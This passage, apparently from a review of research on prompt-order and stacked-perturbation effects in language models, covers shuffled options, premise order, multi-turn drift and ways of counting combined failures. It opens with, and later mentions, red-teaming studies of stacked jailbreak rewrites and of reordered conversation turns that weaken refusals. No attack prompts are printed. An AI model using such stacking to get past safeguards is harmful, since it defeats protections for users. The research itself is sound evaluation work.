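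The classifiers add their own errors. Bugnot and colleagues labelled 266 doubly rewritten prompts by hand, and the classifiers agreed with them 91.67% of the time on average. Each prompt needs two classifications, so if the errors were independent, both would be right about 84% of the time.

The study also provides limited evidence about order. The researchers ran both orders of every pair, but they compared each pair with its individual members, not with the same pair reversed. One order could pass and the other fail because of a tiny difference in success rates, while two orders with very different rates could both fail. The researchers do report that the results were asymmetric.

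Bugnot and colleagues deliberately chose older models that usually refused direct harmful requests but did not block every weak attack, since uniform refusal would have hidden any interaction between the steps. The success rates may therefore be a poor guide to current models, especially since the pairs that passed differed so much among the three tested. The persistence results depend on the rewriters, because the classifiers score the prompt, not the target's reply. A more capable rewriter might follow its instructions even when an earlier step has garbled the text, or it might repair that text more thoroughly and erase the earlier step more often.

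## The same content in a different arrangement

Three passages can be added to a prompt, one at a time, in six orders. If each passage has its own reserved slot, all six orders produce the same arrangement. If each new passage goes at the front, they produce six different arrangements. A single order can also produce any of the six arrangements, depending on where each passage is inserted. Shuffling content therefore tests something different from applying the same edits in two orders.

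The number of arrangements grows quickly as pieces are added to a prompt. Thomason and Klasky (2024), in *Prompt Phrase Ordering Using Large Language Models in HPC*, combined a maths question with up to four stock phrases, such as "Let's think step by step", in every selection and order. All five pieces can be arranged in 120 ways, and prompts that left out some phrases brought the total to 261. On a small Llama 3 model, accuracy varied more among prompts with more phrases.

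### Why position matters

The order of the answer options in a multiple-choice question usually doesn't affect which one is right. But a model can attend only to earlier text, so it can use the first option when processing the second, but not vice versa. Swapping the options changes which one it can use when processing the other.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, show exactly where order enters the calculation. In simplified form, attention gives the token at position *i* this result:

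$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,W(x_j + p_{ij})$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of numbers representing token *j*, *p*ᵢⱼ encodes its position, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and *W* is a learned matrix. The attention mask *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if token *i* may use information from token *j* and 0 if not. Reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it, so order can matter only through the mask and the position codes, which also influence the weights.

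A model that learns to give the same answer in every order may still represent the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of rules, such as F(3) = 7, in 50 different orders. The more accurate models tended to have internal representations that separated the orders more clearly.

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini about a son who could build a Lego castle and a daughter who could design a Lego garden, and asked which was smarter. The model chose the son when "my son" was the first option and the daughter when "my daughter" was. But they ran each version only once, so the difference could have been chance.

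### FACET-PROBE

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) reports a much larger test, FACET-PROBE, which includes a check for chance. It covered 18 models that accept both text and images, all available in May 2026. Six were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other 12 had publicly available weights. The test used questions from 12 datasets and included more than 400,000 trials.

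The researchers shuffled five kinds of content: answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents from a search, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. For each question, they drew six orders at random and gave the same six to every model. If a question had too few pieces for six different orders, they repeated some orders. When they shuffled answer options, they compared the content of the chosen option, not its letter, because shuffling can change which letter is correct.

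Shuffling the images changes the meaning of a question about "the second image", so the researchers removed order-dependent questions from the image results. This eliminated 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset but only five of the 200 in another.

A question counts as flipped if the six orders produce more than one answer. Over *N* questions, the flip rate is

$$\text{FlipRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{flip}_i$$

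where flipᵢ is 1 if question *i* flipped and 0 if it did not. This is a strict measure. If five orders give "Paris" and one gives "Lyon", the question counts as flipped, although only five of the 15 possible pairs of orders disagree. Testing more orders can only raise the rate, so studies that use different numbers of orders are not directly comparable.

| Content shuffled | Average of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B |
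|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images together | 50% | 25% | 84% |
| Evidence passages | 41% | 13% | 72% |
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 79% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% | 41% |
| Images | 24% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini-Pro 3.1 had the lowest average flip rate across the five kinds of content, at 13.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 17%, ChatGPT 5.5 averaged 19%, and the smallest Qwen model averaged 62%. More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95, but many of the models are closely related, so they are not independent evidence.

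The table is less reliable for showing which kind of content is most sensitive to order, because each row uses different datasets. The answers to the mixed questions were also often whole paragraphs, so another language model had to judge whether they agreed. On questions with short, known answers, using the judge model gave a flip rate 4.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher than comparing answers directly with the correct one.

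Order sometimes had no measurable effect. Paruchuri and colleagues also shuffled the descriptions of software tools that two Gemini models could choose from. None of 200 test items flipped when the request made clear which tool was needed, but more than half of the items in a harder set did.

### How many of the flips are chance

Even without shuffling, six runs of the same prompt may not all agree. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer to each question in 2% of runs. The chance of at least one departure in six runs is 1 − 0.98⁶, so the flip rate would be about 11% even if order had no effect.

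Paruchuri and colleagues therefore ran the original order of each question six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{FlipRate}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{FlipRate}_{\text{repeated}}$$

They made this comparison at a temperature of zero on some of the datasets, using only Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3. On two medical datasets, the results were as follows:

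| Content and model | Shuffled | Repeated | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Pro | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| Images, Flash | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| Evidence passages, Pro | 20% | 11% | 9 |
| Evidence passages, Flash | 21% | 15% | 6 |

The excess is about 29–70% of the shuffled rate in these four comparisons. For answer options in a set of general exam questions, it was about 51–75%. Order therefore seems to affect these models, but a large share of their flips would probably have happened without shuffling.

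The individual figures are uncertain. The image results cover 195 questions, so a 4-point excess is only about eight questions. The control also repeats only the original order, and a model might be less consistent in some other orders. However, results from all six closed models provide supporting evidence. When the researchers ran every order three times and took the majority answer, which should remove much of the random variation, the flip rate changed by at most 4 points.

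The researchers did not run the temperature-zero control on the 12 open models, which have most of the highest flip rates. Those models ran locally with greedy decoding, which should leave less room for chance, but nobody has measured how much. The averages of 24–50% are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the order itself changed an answer across these six orders.

At temperatures of 0.7 and above, the excess shrank to between about 0.8 and 2.2 points. Random variation had already flipped the answers to many of the questions that a change of order would have flipped, so subtracting it left a smaller excess. The drop therefore doesn't mean that order stopped mattering. A measure based on accuracy, corrected for random variation, fell much less.

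Paruchuri and colleagues also shuffled the turns of conversations but left the results out of their main findings. On one benchmark, accuracy was only 0.7% even in the original order, so nearly every flip would have been from one wrong answer to another. On others, the flip rate depended heavily on the scoring. Exact comparison of short answers gave 8.5–18.5% for the two Gemini models on artificial conversations, while language-model judges gave 50–85% on samples from other benchmarks. Agreement between two judges was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

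### Rewrites that fail in only one layout

Shuffling can also change whether another perturbation does harm. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, using Qwen3-32B and a set of multiple-choice logic questions. They had a language model paraphrase the questions, restructure their grammar or insert irrelevant text. They then presented each version with its answer options in four rotated orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC).

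The main comparison covers 538 rewrites of 189 questions. Qwen3-32B answered the original wording of every question correctly in all four orders, so a wrong answer after a rewrite could not be due to the layout alone. Thirty-two rewrites caused a failure in at least one order. Of these, 28 did so in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four.

Someone who tested only one order would therefore have missed most of the harmful rewrites and wrongly concluded that the ones they found were harmful in general. Random sampling can't explain the pattern, because Hu and colleagues took the option with the highest score.

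The 37 failures among the 2,152 combinations of rewrite and order were somewhat clustered. Four rewrites failed in more than one order, when about one would have if failures were independent and equally likely everywhere. Some rewrites or questions were probably more fragile than others, but there were too few failures to estimate the difference well.

The same kind of language model wrote and screened the rewrites, and no human independently checked them, so some may have changed the meaning. But a rewrite that changed the correct answer would probably have failed in all four orders, and no rewrite did. A more important limitation is that the model had to answer the original question correctly in every order. This requirement removed many questions on which the model was already unreliable, and with them 12 of the 27 failures the researchers had found earlier using the original order.

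This result also shows that two perturbations can interact strongly even when the order of applying them makes no difference. If a rewrite changes only the question and a shuffle moves only the answer options, applying them in either order produces the same text, so there can be no order gap. The harm done by the rewrite still depends on how the shuffle arranges the options.

### The order of premises

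Earlier work found that position can have large effects on reasoning. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models logic puzzles with rules such as "If A then B" and changed the order of the rules. On puzzles that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo gave a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, and between 76% and 84.5% in other orders. The models tended to use the rules in the order given, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented a fact that made it apply. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues propose more generally that models reason better when information comes in the order they need it.

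Order still matters for some newer models, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) reports tests on grade-school maths questions in Hindi and Malayalam. With one style of prompt, reordering the questions lowered Param-2-17B's accuracy from 66.49% to 33.41%, but Qwen3-30B's only from 44.96% to 42.15%. Reordering can also help. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the tested models less likely to commit certain fallacies, as it often does with people.

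The position of an edit within an argument may matter too. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers reworded some of the premises in chains of comparisons, for example by turning a "before" statement into the equivalent "after" statement. They kept the premise order and the number of rewordings the same and varied only which premises they reworded. GPT-5's accuracy was 90.5% when the reworded premises were mostly the last links in the chain, and 82.8% when they were spread along it.

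### Removing the order

McIlroy-Young and colleagues developed a method called Set-Based Prompting that makes a model's output independent of the order of chosen segments. It changes the two parts of the attention calculation that carry order, and does not require retraining:

1. The user marks the segments whose order should not matter, such as the answer options.
2. The software restarts the position numbers at the beginning of each segment, so that all the segments appear to start in the same place. Text after the segments continues from the end of the longest one.
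3. The software changes the mask so that a token in one segment can use the text before the segments and the earlier tokens in its own segment, but nothing in the other segments.
4. Text after the segments can use all of them, as usual.

The researchers illustrate this with the phrase "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", treating each word as one token. The two segments are "aptly quick" and "light reddy brown".

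| Token | Usual position | New position | Earlier tokens it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | none |
| aptly | 2 | 2 | the |
| quick | 3 | 3 | the, aptly |
| light | 4 | 2 | the |
| reddy | 5 | 3 | the, light |
| brown | 6 | 4 | the, light, reddy |
| fox | 7 | 5 | all six |

If the segments swap places, every token keeps its new position and can use the same tokens as before. Only the order of the terms in the sum changes, so the result is the same except for possible rounding differences.

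Set-Based Prompting has two drawbacks. The model can no longer compare one segment with another while processing them, and it never saw inputs like this in training. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy stayed within the range given by the normal and reversed orders for every model except one version of Llama 3. On a broader exam benchmark, where the researchers tried all 24 orders of four options, the method did at least as well as a typical order on the Llama 2 models, but only about as well as the worst order on Llama 3.

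Training can apparently remove this loss of accuracy. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea, under the name "tree attention", on models that choose from a list of options without writing text. Adding it to a finished model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while a model trained with it from the start was as accurate as the ordinary one.

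Liu and colleagues also measured how much order affected ten existing models of this type. On difficult knowledge questions, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy when an answer counted only if it was right in every order tested. The loss for OpenAI's model rose from 2.2% with four options to 55.8% with 151. Part of that increase may come from the method, since the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, so the model had many more chances to fail on longer lists.

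Set-Based Prompting removes only the order of the marked segments. The order of words within a segment still matters, as does the position of the whole group in the prompt. Labels such as "A" and "B" bring the order back, because they are part of the text and move to different options when the options are shuffled. The method can't undo differences in wording, such as those that result from adding typos before a paraphrase rather than after it. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so ordinary users can't apply it to closed models, as Guan and colleagues point out.

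### Asking the model to ignore order

People who use closed models can still change the prompt, but Paruchuri and colleagues found this unreliable in FACET-PROBE. Asking the model to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering lowered Gemini-Pro's flip rate on medical evidence passages from 30% to 18%, but raised Gemini-Flash's from 26% to 30%. It made no difference to either model on visual maths questions, although their flip rates of 29% and 35% left plenty of room for improvement. A short warning about order raised the flip rate by an average of 2 points across five models.

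When the researchers raised Gemini-Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, its flip rate on the difficult questions about medical passages fell from 41% to 28%. The extra reasoning had almost no effect on easier exam questions, where the rate was already about 11%.

Majority voting across several orders also brought only small gains. In the Gemini tests, average accuracy was 62.9% with one order, 64.8% with a vote across three and 64.0% with a vote across six. Combining remedies could make the problem worse. After the researchers added a step that reconciled several answers to the standard-form prompt, the flip rate on the medical passages rose from 18% to 29% for Gemini-Pro and from 30% to 40% for Gemini-Flash.

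## How earlier turns of a conversation change the effect of later ones

Swapping two of the user's messages in a conversation can also change the model's reply between them, which then becomes part of the input for later turns. Someone who shuffles passages within a single prompt, by contrast, controls everything the model reads before it answers.

### A history that includes the model's replies

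Let *u*ₜ be the user's message at turn *t*, *a*ₜ the model's reply, and *H*ₜ the history after that turn. The history starts empty, apart from any instructions from the developer, and grows by the same rule at every turn:

$$a_t \sim P(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad H_t = (H_{t-1}, u_t, a_t)$$

The model draws its reply from probabilities that depend on the whole history and the new message. The message and the reply then become part of the history. Since the first reply *a*₁ is part of *H*₁, and *H*₁ is part of every later history, a different first reply can alter all later replies.

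Suppose a user sends two messages, one asking for a main course for Saturday's dinner and the other mentioning that a guest is vegetarian. If the message about the guest comes first, the model might acknowledge it, then suggest mushroom risotto when asked for a dish. If the request comes first, the model might suggest roast chicken with lemon and thyme, then replace the chicken with cauliflower and keep the lemon and thyme after learning about the guest. Both final dishes are vegetarian, but the cauliflower dish is a revision of an earlier suggestion. If the user had put both sentences in one message, the model would have had no earlier suggestion to revise.

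Two edits to one text can produce the same text in either order. Two different messages can't, because the transcript records which came first. They can still commute in answers. If the user sends *m* and then *m*′, the probability that the final reply gives answer *a* is a sum over every possible reply *r* to the first message:

$$P(a \mid m \text{ first}) = \sum_r P(r \mid m)\,P(a \mid m, r, m')$$

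Swapping the user's messages *m* and *m*′ changes their order and probably also changes the model's first reply, which now responds to *m*′ instead of *m*. An experimenter can separate these effects by inserting the same fixed reply, such as "Acknowledged", in both orders. Any remaining difference beyond chance comes from the order of the user's messages.

### How an earlier turn can act

An earlier message can change what later words mean. In "How old is he?", "he" means Alex after a question about Alex and Bob after a question about Bob. The model should answer differently in the two cases, so a changed answer isn't a failure.

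An earlier turn can also commit the model to an answer. For example, the model may adapt the chicken recipe instead of choosing a new dish. This effect depends on the model's earlier replies.

Extra turns make the context longer and may distract the model, even when they change nothing about the task. A conversation can also leave it unclear which instruction is current. If the user says that dinner is for four, suggests making it six, and then drops the idea, the correct number is still four, but both numbers remain in the context.

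Researchers have tested the effects of earlier replies, added length and outdated instructions, mostly by adding or removing parts of a conversation. They usually try to exclude changes in meaning, because these change the correct answer.

### Spreading a task over several messages

Much of this research builds on *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks into pieces. For example, a maths problem about making snowballs became five messages, with the question first and details such as the rate of melting later. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

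Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several turns than when they were given complete. When given the same pieces as a list in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller experiment, two models performed worse even when the task was split into only two pieces.

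Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that repeated every piece. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with this reminder, compared with 90.9% when the same list was the whole prompt. In both cases the last message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier turns appear to have lowered the score by about 14 percentage points.

Chance also affects conversations more than single prompts. At a temperature of zero, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs on the same task was 2.8 points with complete instructions, but around 30 points when the task was spread over several turns. A small difference in one reply can change the simulated user's next message, and then the reply to that. Comparing two orders of a conversation is therefore much noisier than comparing two prompts.

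Some of the 39% loss might be an effect of order. After a fixed opening question, the simulated user chose which piece to reveal next. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, describe this order as a random shuffle. They put the pieces into a natural sequence for their own tests, so that disordered information could not explain any loss. Testing the same pieces in both the shuffled and natural sequences would show how much the order contributed.

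### Changing one's mind

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks to study what happens when a user reconsiders. They tested eight models on maths, code, database queries and calls to software tools.

In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 per pound. The total is $300. In one version, the user gives the quantities and price over several turns. The other versions add two user messages after the user states the number of bags. In these messages, the user either asks neutral questions about why the number matters, or proposes two bags instead and then accepts or rejects the change.

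| Version | Correct answer in the example | Accuracy over several turns | Accuracy in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | $300 | 55.43% | 91.73% |
| Neutral questions | $300 | 51.00% | no such version |
| Change accepted | $150 | 49.88% | 85.11% |
| Change rejected | $300 | 47.37% | 84.21% |

Spreading the task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36.30 percentage points, and adding neutral questions lowered it by another 4.43. Compared with the uninterrupted conversation, accuracy was 5.55 points lower when the user accepted a proposed change and 8.06 points lower when the user rejected it. Neutral questions alone produced a loss more than half as large as each of these, which suggests that much of the harm came from the interruption. The proposed change added 1.12 points to the loss when accepted and 3.63 when rejected, even though a rejected change leaves the task exactly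 as it was.

The single-message versions help separate the possible causes. Stating the revised task directly gave 90.85% accuracy, so the revised tasks were not much harder than the originals. Adding a proposal and a decision to the end of the message lowered accuracy by 5.74 points if the user accepted the change and by 7.52 if the user rejected it. The model had not yet replied to anything, so an outdated instruction can lower accuracy just by being in the text. A conversation may still make this worse, since a rejected change lost about 8% of the answers the models otherwise got right in one message and about 15% over several turns.

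Many of the errors fit this explanation. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user proposed changing Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then withdrew the change, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and answered $8. Chen and colleagues found that 59.63% of the answers that were correct in the uninterrupted conversation but wrong after a rejected change contained the rejected content. After an accepted change, 30.97% of the new errors contained the old requirement. These figures are upper limits on how often such content caused the error, because the automatic check also counted mentions in explanations and comments.

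Some models did better in code. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash were right at least 85% of the time in all four multi-turn versions, but Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 88% to 58% after the neutral questions. The proposed code changes were also simple, since they only renamed the function.

On four models, four rounds of neutral questions lowered accuracy by 8.13 points, while four rounds of proposing and rejecting different changes lowered it by 20.77 points. Both kinds of conversation added the same number of user messages, so the number of turns cannot explain the whole difference.

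Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, studied larger changes, in which the user moves from one task to a related one. They built each conversation backwards from an ordinary test question, so that the final request matched the original question and had the same correct answer. On grade-school maths, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% with a single message, 97.0% after two revised details and 87.5% after two changes of task. With two of each, plus two newly revealed details, it scored 80.5%.

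The researchers also asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revised details, but only 82% after two changes of task, so losing track of the current request seems to be part of the problem. In a test on database questions, restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy after changes of task from 65% to 75%. This was still below the 80% it scored with a single message, though the gap was only five questions out of 100.

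### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the model's own replies more directly. They recorded conversations with five models on tasks from Laban and colleagues' collection. They then replayed the same user messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

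With neutral replies, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 on a 100-point scale. Spreading the tasks over several turns had lowered the five models' scores by an average of 18.6 points, so neutral replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software tools but fell by 13.3 points on code, where earlier replies may have contained useful work. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, neutral replies corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

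Replacing the replies also shortened the history, which might itself have raised the score. Li and colleagues checked this on 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The score rose by 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9-point gain from the short version. The shorter history therefore explains little of the effect, although one word repeated many times may be less distracting than ordinary text.

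The researchers next replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. After each replacement, the model regenerated all its later replies. Among the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 76 (48.4%) had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. How close the replaced reply was to the end made almost no difference.

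The 48.4% is hard to interpret because each conversation had several chances to succeed, with about six replacements tried on average. If replaying a failed conversation had a 10% chance of success even with no replacement, six attempts would produce at least one success 47% of the time. The true chance may be below 10% at a temperature of zero, but results still varied between runs. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, 17 did not give the same kind of result every time. Replaying the original conversations unchanged would provide the proper baseline.

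How much using several turns lowers performance also depends on the experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points in this study, but about 29.5 in Chen and colleagues' tests. The studies used partly different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the difference is a reason not to treat a drop of 36 points, or 39%, as the general effect of using several turns.

### Long discussions and long reading

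Earlier turns can also change a model's answers to questions that have no agreed answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, had them complete another activity, and then asked again. The researchers use "belief" to mean the position a model states and do not claim to measure inner conviction.

The discussions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about safety. Either two models debated an issue, or one model tried to persuade the other. In the other activities, models read long texts or did online research, then answered 51 political survey questions. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

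| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which the choice of tool or action implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. After debates, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases. When the researchers varied the persuasion between two and ten rounds, the models' stated positions changed early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

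Longer reading had a less consistent effect. With two conservative texts, positions generally changed more as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with two progressive texts, any change usually came early.

The figures for discussion and reading cannot be compared directly because they come from different questions. The researchers also chose safety questions on which the paired models initially disagreed, which left plenty of room for persuasion. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's political answers changed after research, so random variation is unlikely to account for the 13.5% that changed after reading. This is a rough check, and it applies only to GPT-5 and those questions.

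The study compares answers before and after an activity, so it shows that what a model has read or discussed can affect its later answers. It does not show whether the same arguments in a different order would have had a different effect.

### The same messages in a different order

There is good evidence that conversation history matters, but few experiments reorder the same messages while keeping everything else fixed. In one analysis that comes close, Tack and colleagues compared conversations that ended just after a change of task with others in which the user revealed or revised further details afterwards. Accuracy was lower in the second group. The groups had similar accuracy on the original questions, but they were not the same conversations with two messages swapped.

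Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, kept more of the experiment fixed. They gave coding agents (models that can edit and run software) the same final requirements through five different histories. Each history either stated the requirements directly, repeated them, split them across messages, replaced an old rule, or cancelled a temporary one. The agents started from the same code each time and had to pass the same tests.

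Average success was 78.8% with the direct version and 78.7% across the other four. But of 100 runs that succeeded with the direct version, 35 had a matching run that failed with at least one of the others. Gains and losses may again be cancelling in the average, but these failures could also be due to chance. If an agent had a 10% chance of failing with any history, about 34% of direct successes would be followed by at least one failure in four further runs. Simple repetition produced the most failures (19) and replacing an old rule produced eight, so the pattern does not suggest that revisions were especially confusing.

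Wu and colleagues acknowledge this randomness and do not claim to have isolated a cause. The agents saw the entire history before starting work, so the model's replies could not have contributed to the effect. In effect, the study compares different ways of writing one long request, some of which contain rules missing from the others.

In *MORTAR*, Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024) shuffled the same questions within conversations. Their method first checks whether each question still means the same thing after shuffling. A language model rewrites the question to make sense alone, once using the original context and once using the shuffled context. "How old is he?" might become "How old is Alex?" in the original context and "How old is Bob?" in the shuffled one. The method then compares the two rewritten questions and the answers to them. It requires the tested model to give the same answer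 only if the two versions are similar enough.

This check deals with changes in meaning, but not with the model's own mistakes. Guo and colleagues represent the history by the user's questions alone, on the grounds that an ideal system's replies follow from those questions. A real model may answer an early question wrongly in one order and correctly in the other, then build on whichever answer it gave. Across eight systems, MORTAR found 51% more faults per test than the best single-turn method. That figure combines shuffling with deleting and repeating questions, so it does not isolate the effect of order.

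MORTAR also stacks these changes, and their order can matter. If all the choices are random and equally likely, shuffling and deleting can be done in either order, because every sequence of surviving questions has the same probability either way. But the order of deleting and repeating matters, because if a question is repeated first, one copy may survive the deletion of the other. MORTAR deletes first, so a deleted question cannot reappear.

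*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that shuffling the same earlier scenes made models less likely to comply with requests they should refuse. This is more direct evidence that order matters than any comparison between a long history and none. The evidence is weaker for ordinary questions, partly because Paruchuri and colleagues' results for shuffled turns depended heavily on the scoring method.

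Chen and colleagues' materials could support a cleaner test. In some conversations, they added neutral questions after a rejected change, which lowered accuracy further. Moving those questions before the proposed change would not alter the correct answer. Running both orders with Li and colleagues' neutral replies would show whether the order of the user's messages matters by itself, and running them with the model's real replies would show how much those replies add.

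## Whether stacked changes cause failures that single changes do not

A model might answer a question correctly when it contains typos alone or a misleading sentence alone, but incorrectly when it contains both. To find such failures, researchers need four versions of each question: the clean prompt, each change alone, and the stack. Few studies include all four. Golsefid notes that most earlier work applied one or a few kinds of change in isolation. Some studies test only the stack. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) put contradictions, extra detail, ambiguous references and outdated information into the same 500 banking prompts. The judged quality of the answers fell by about a third, but no group of prompts contained just one kind of change, so it is unclear what the combination added.

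### Four predictions for a stack

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly. Change A breaks 20 of them, meaning the model now gets them wrong. Change B breaks 15, including 5 that A also breaks. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of questions that A and B break, and *c* the share that both break. There are at least four ways to predict how many questions A and B will break when stacked.

| Rule | Assumption | Formula | Prediction |
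|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single change | The weaker change adds nothing | max(*a*, *b*) | 20 |
| Sum | The two losses add up | *a* + *b* | 35 |
| Union | The stack breaks every question that A or B breaks alone, and no others | *a* + *b* − *c* | 30 |
| Independence | B breaks the same share of the questions that survive A as it does of all questions | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 32 |

If failures under A and B were independent, the two changes would share three failures (15% of 20). They share five in this example, so the union of their failures is slightly smaller than independence predicts. You would expect this if some questions are likely to fail under almost any change.

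Now suppose the stack breaks 25 questions. That is more than either change breaks alone, but fewer than the sum or union of their separate failures, and fewer than expected if the changes acted independently. A researcher could accurately report either that stacking makes failures worse or that the stack is sub-additive. Bugnot and colleagues used the worst single change as their standard for jailbreaks, and only 5–14% of their ordered pairs passed both that test and the check for persistence.

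The total of 25 also leaves open which questions failed. Here are two ways to reach it:

| Result of each change alone | Questions | Stack breaks, case 1 | Stack breaks, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B break the question | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Only A breaks it | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Only B breaks it | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Neither breaks it | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 25 |

In case 1, every failure would also have occurred under A or B alone. In case 2, seven failures are new, and the model correctly answers 12 questions that it got wrong under A or B. Testing A and B separately would not have revealed the seven new failures.

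Thirty different questions fail when A or B is applied alone, so if the stack broke 33, at least three of those failures would be new, even though the stack would still be sub-additive by the sum rule. If the stack broke 30 or fewer, the results would have to be compared question by question to determine whether any failures were new.

In a real test, the model gets some clean questions wrong, and a change may correct some of those by accident, as Tran's swap of easily confused words did. If a change made thirty correct answers wrong and corrected twenty wrong ones, a sum based on accuracy would count ten failures, while a union based on individual questions would count thirty.

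Chance can also produce apparent new failures. If a model has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong in any run, whatever the prompt, then about 7% of the questions will be right in the clean run, with A alone and with B alone, but wrong with the stack (0.9³ × 0.1). That would be enough to explain all seven new failures in case 2.

### How two harmless changes can do harm together

Stacked changes can cause a failure that no single change causes, even if their effects simply add up. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by comparing their scores, and each of two changes lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.6. If the lead starts at 1.0, either change alone leaves the correct answer ahead by 0.4. Both together put it behind by 0.2, so the model answers wrongly only when the changes are stacked.

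If the lead starts at 0.5 instead, A breaks the question, B breaks it, and so does the stack. The sum rule predicts two failures, but there is only one question to fail. In general, if the lead is *m* and the changes lower it by *d*₁ and *d*₂, the stack causes a new failure when

$$\max(d_1, d_2) < m < d_1 + d_2$$

If two changes each reduce the lead by 0.6, stacking them causes new failures on questions with leads between 0.6 and 1.2, while the sum rule counts questions with leads below 0.6 twice. The stack is super-additive if the first group is larger and sub-additive if the second is. The same two changes could therefore be super-additive for a model that answers most questions with a large lead and sub-additive for one that often has very small leads, even though their effects on the scores add up exactly in both models.

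Two changes can also destroy information that the prompt gives twice. Suppose an instruction asks for a distance "in kilometres (km)". One edit deletes anything in brackets, and the other garbles long words beyond recognition. Either edit alone leaves the unit readable, but together they remove it. The model may then answer in miles, but this is a fault in the test, because the stacked edits no longer preserve the instruction's meaning.

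### Typos in second-language English

Many people write to language models in a second language and also make typing errors, so these two changes naturally occur together. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested all four versions on four models and six benchmarks. One program rewrote standard English as a beginner from one of eight language backgrounds might write it, for example by leaving out articles. Another program then added typos at three rates. The rewriting always came first, so the experiment cannot measure an order gap.

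Liu and colleagues used the sum rule. They subtracted the combined loss from the sum of the separate losses:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{rewriting}} + \Delta_{\text{typos}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

A positive δ means that the stack is sub-additive, and a negative δ means that it is super-additive.

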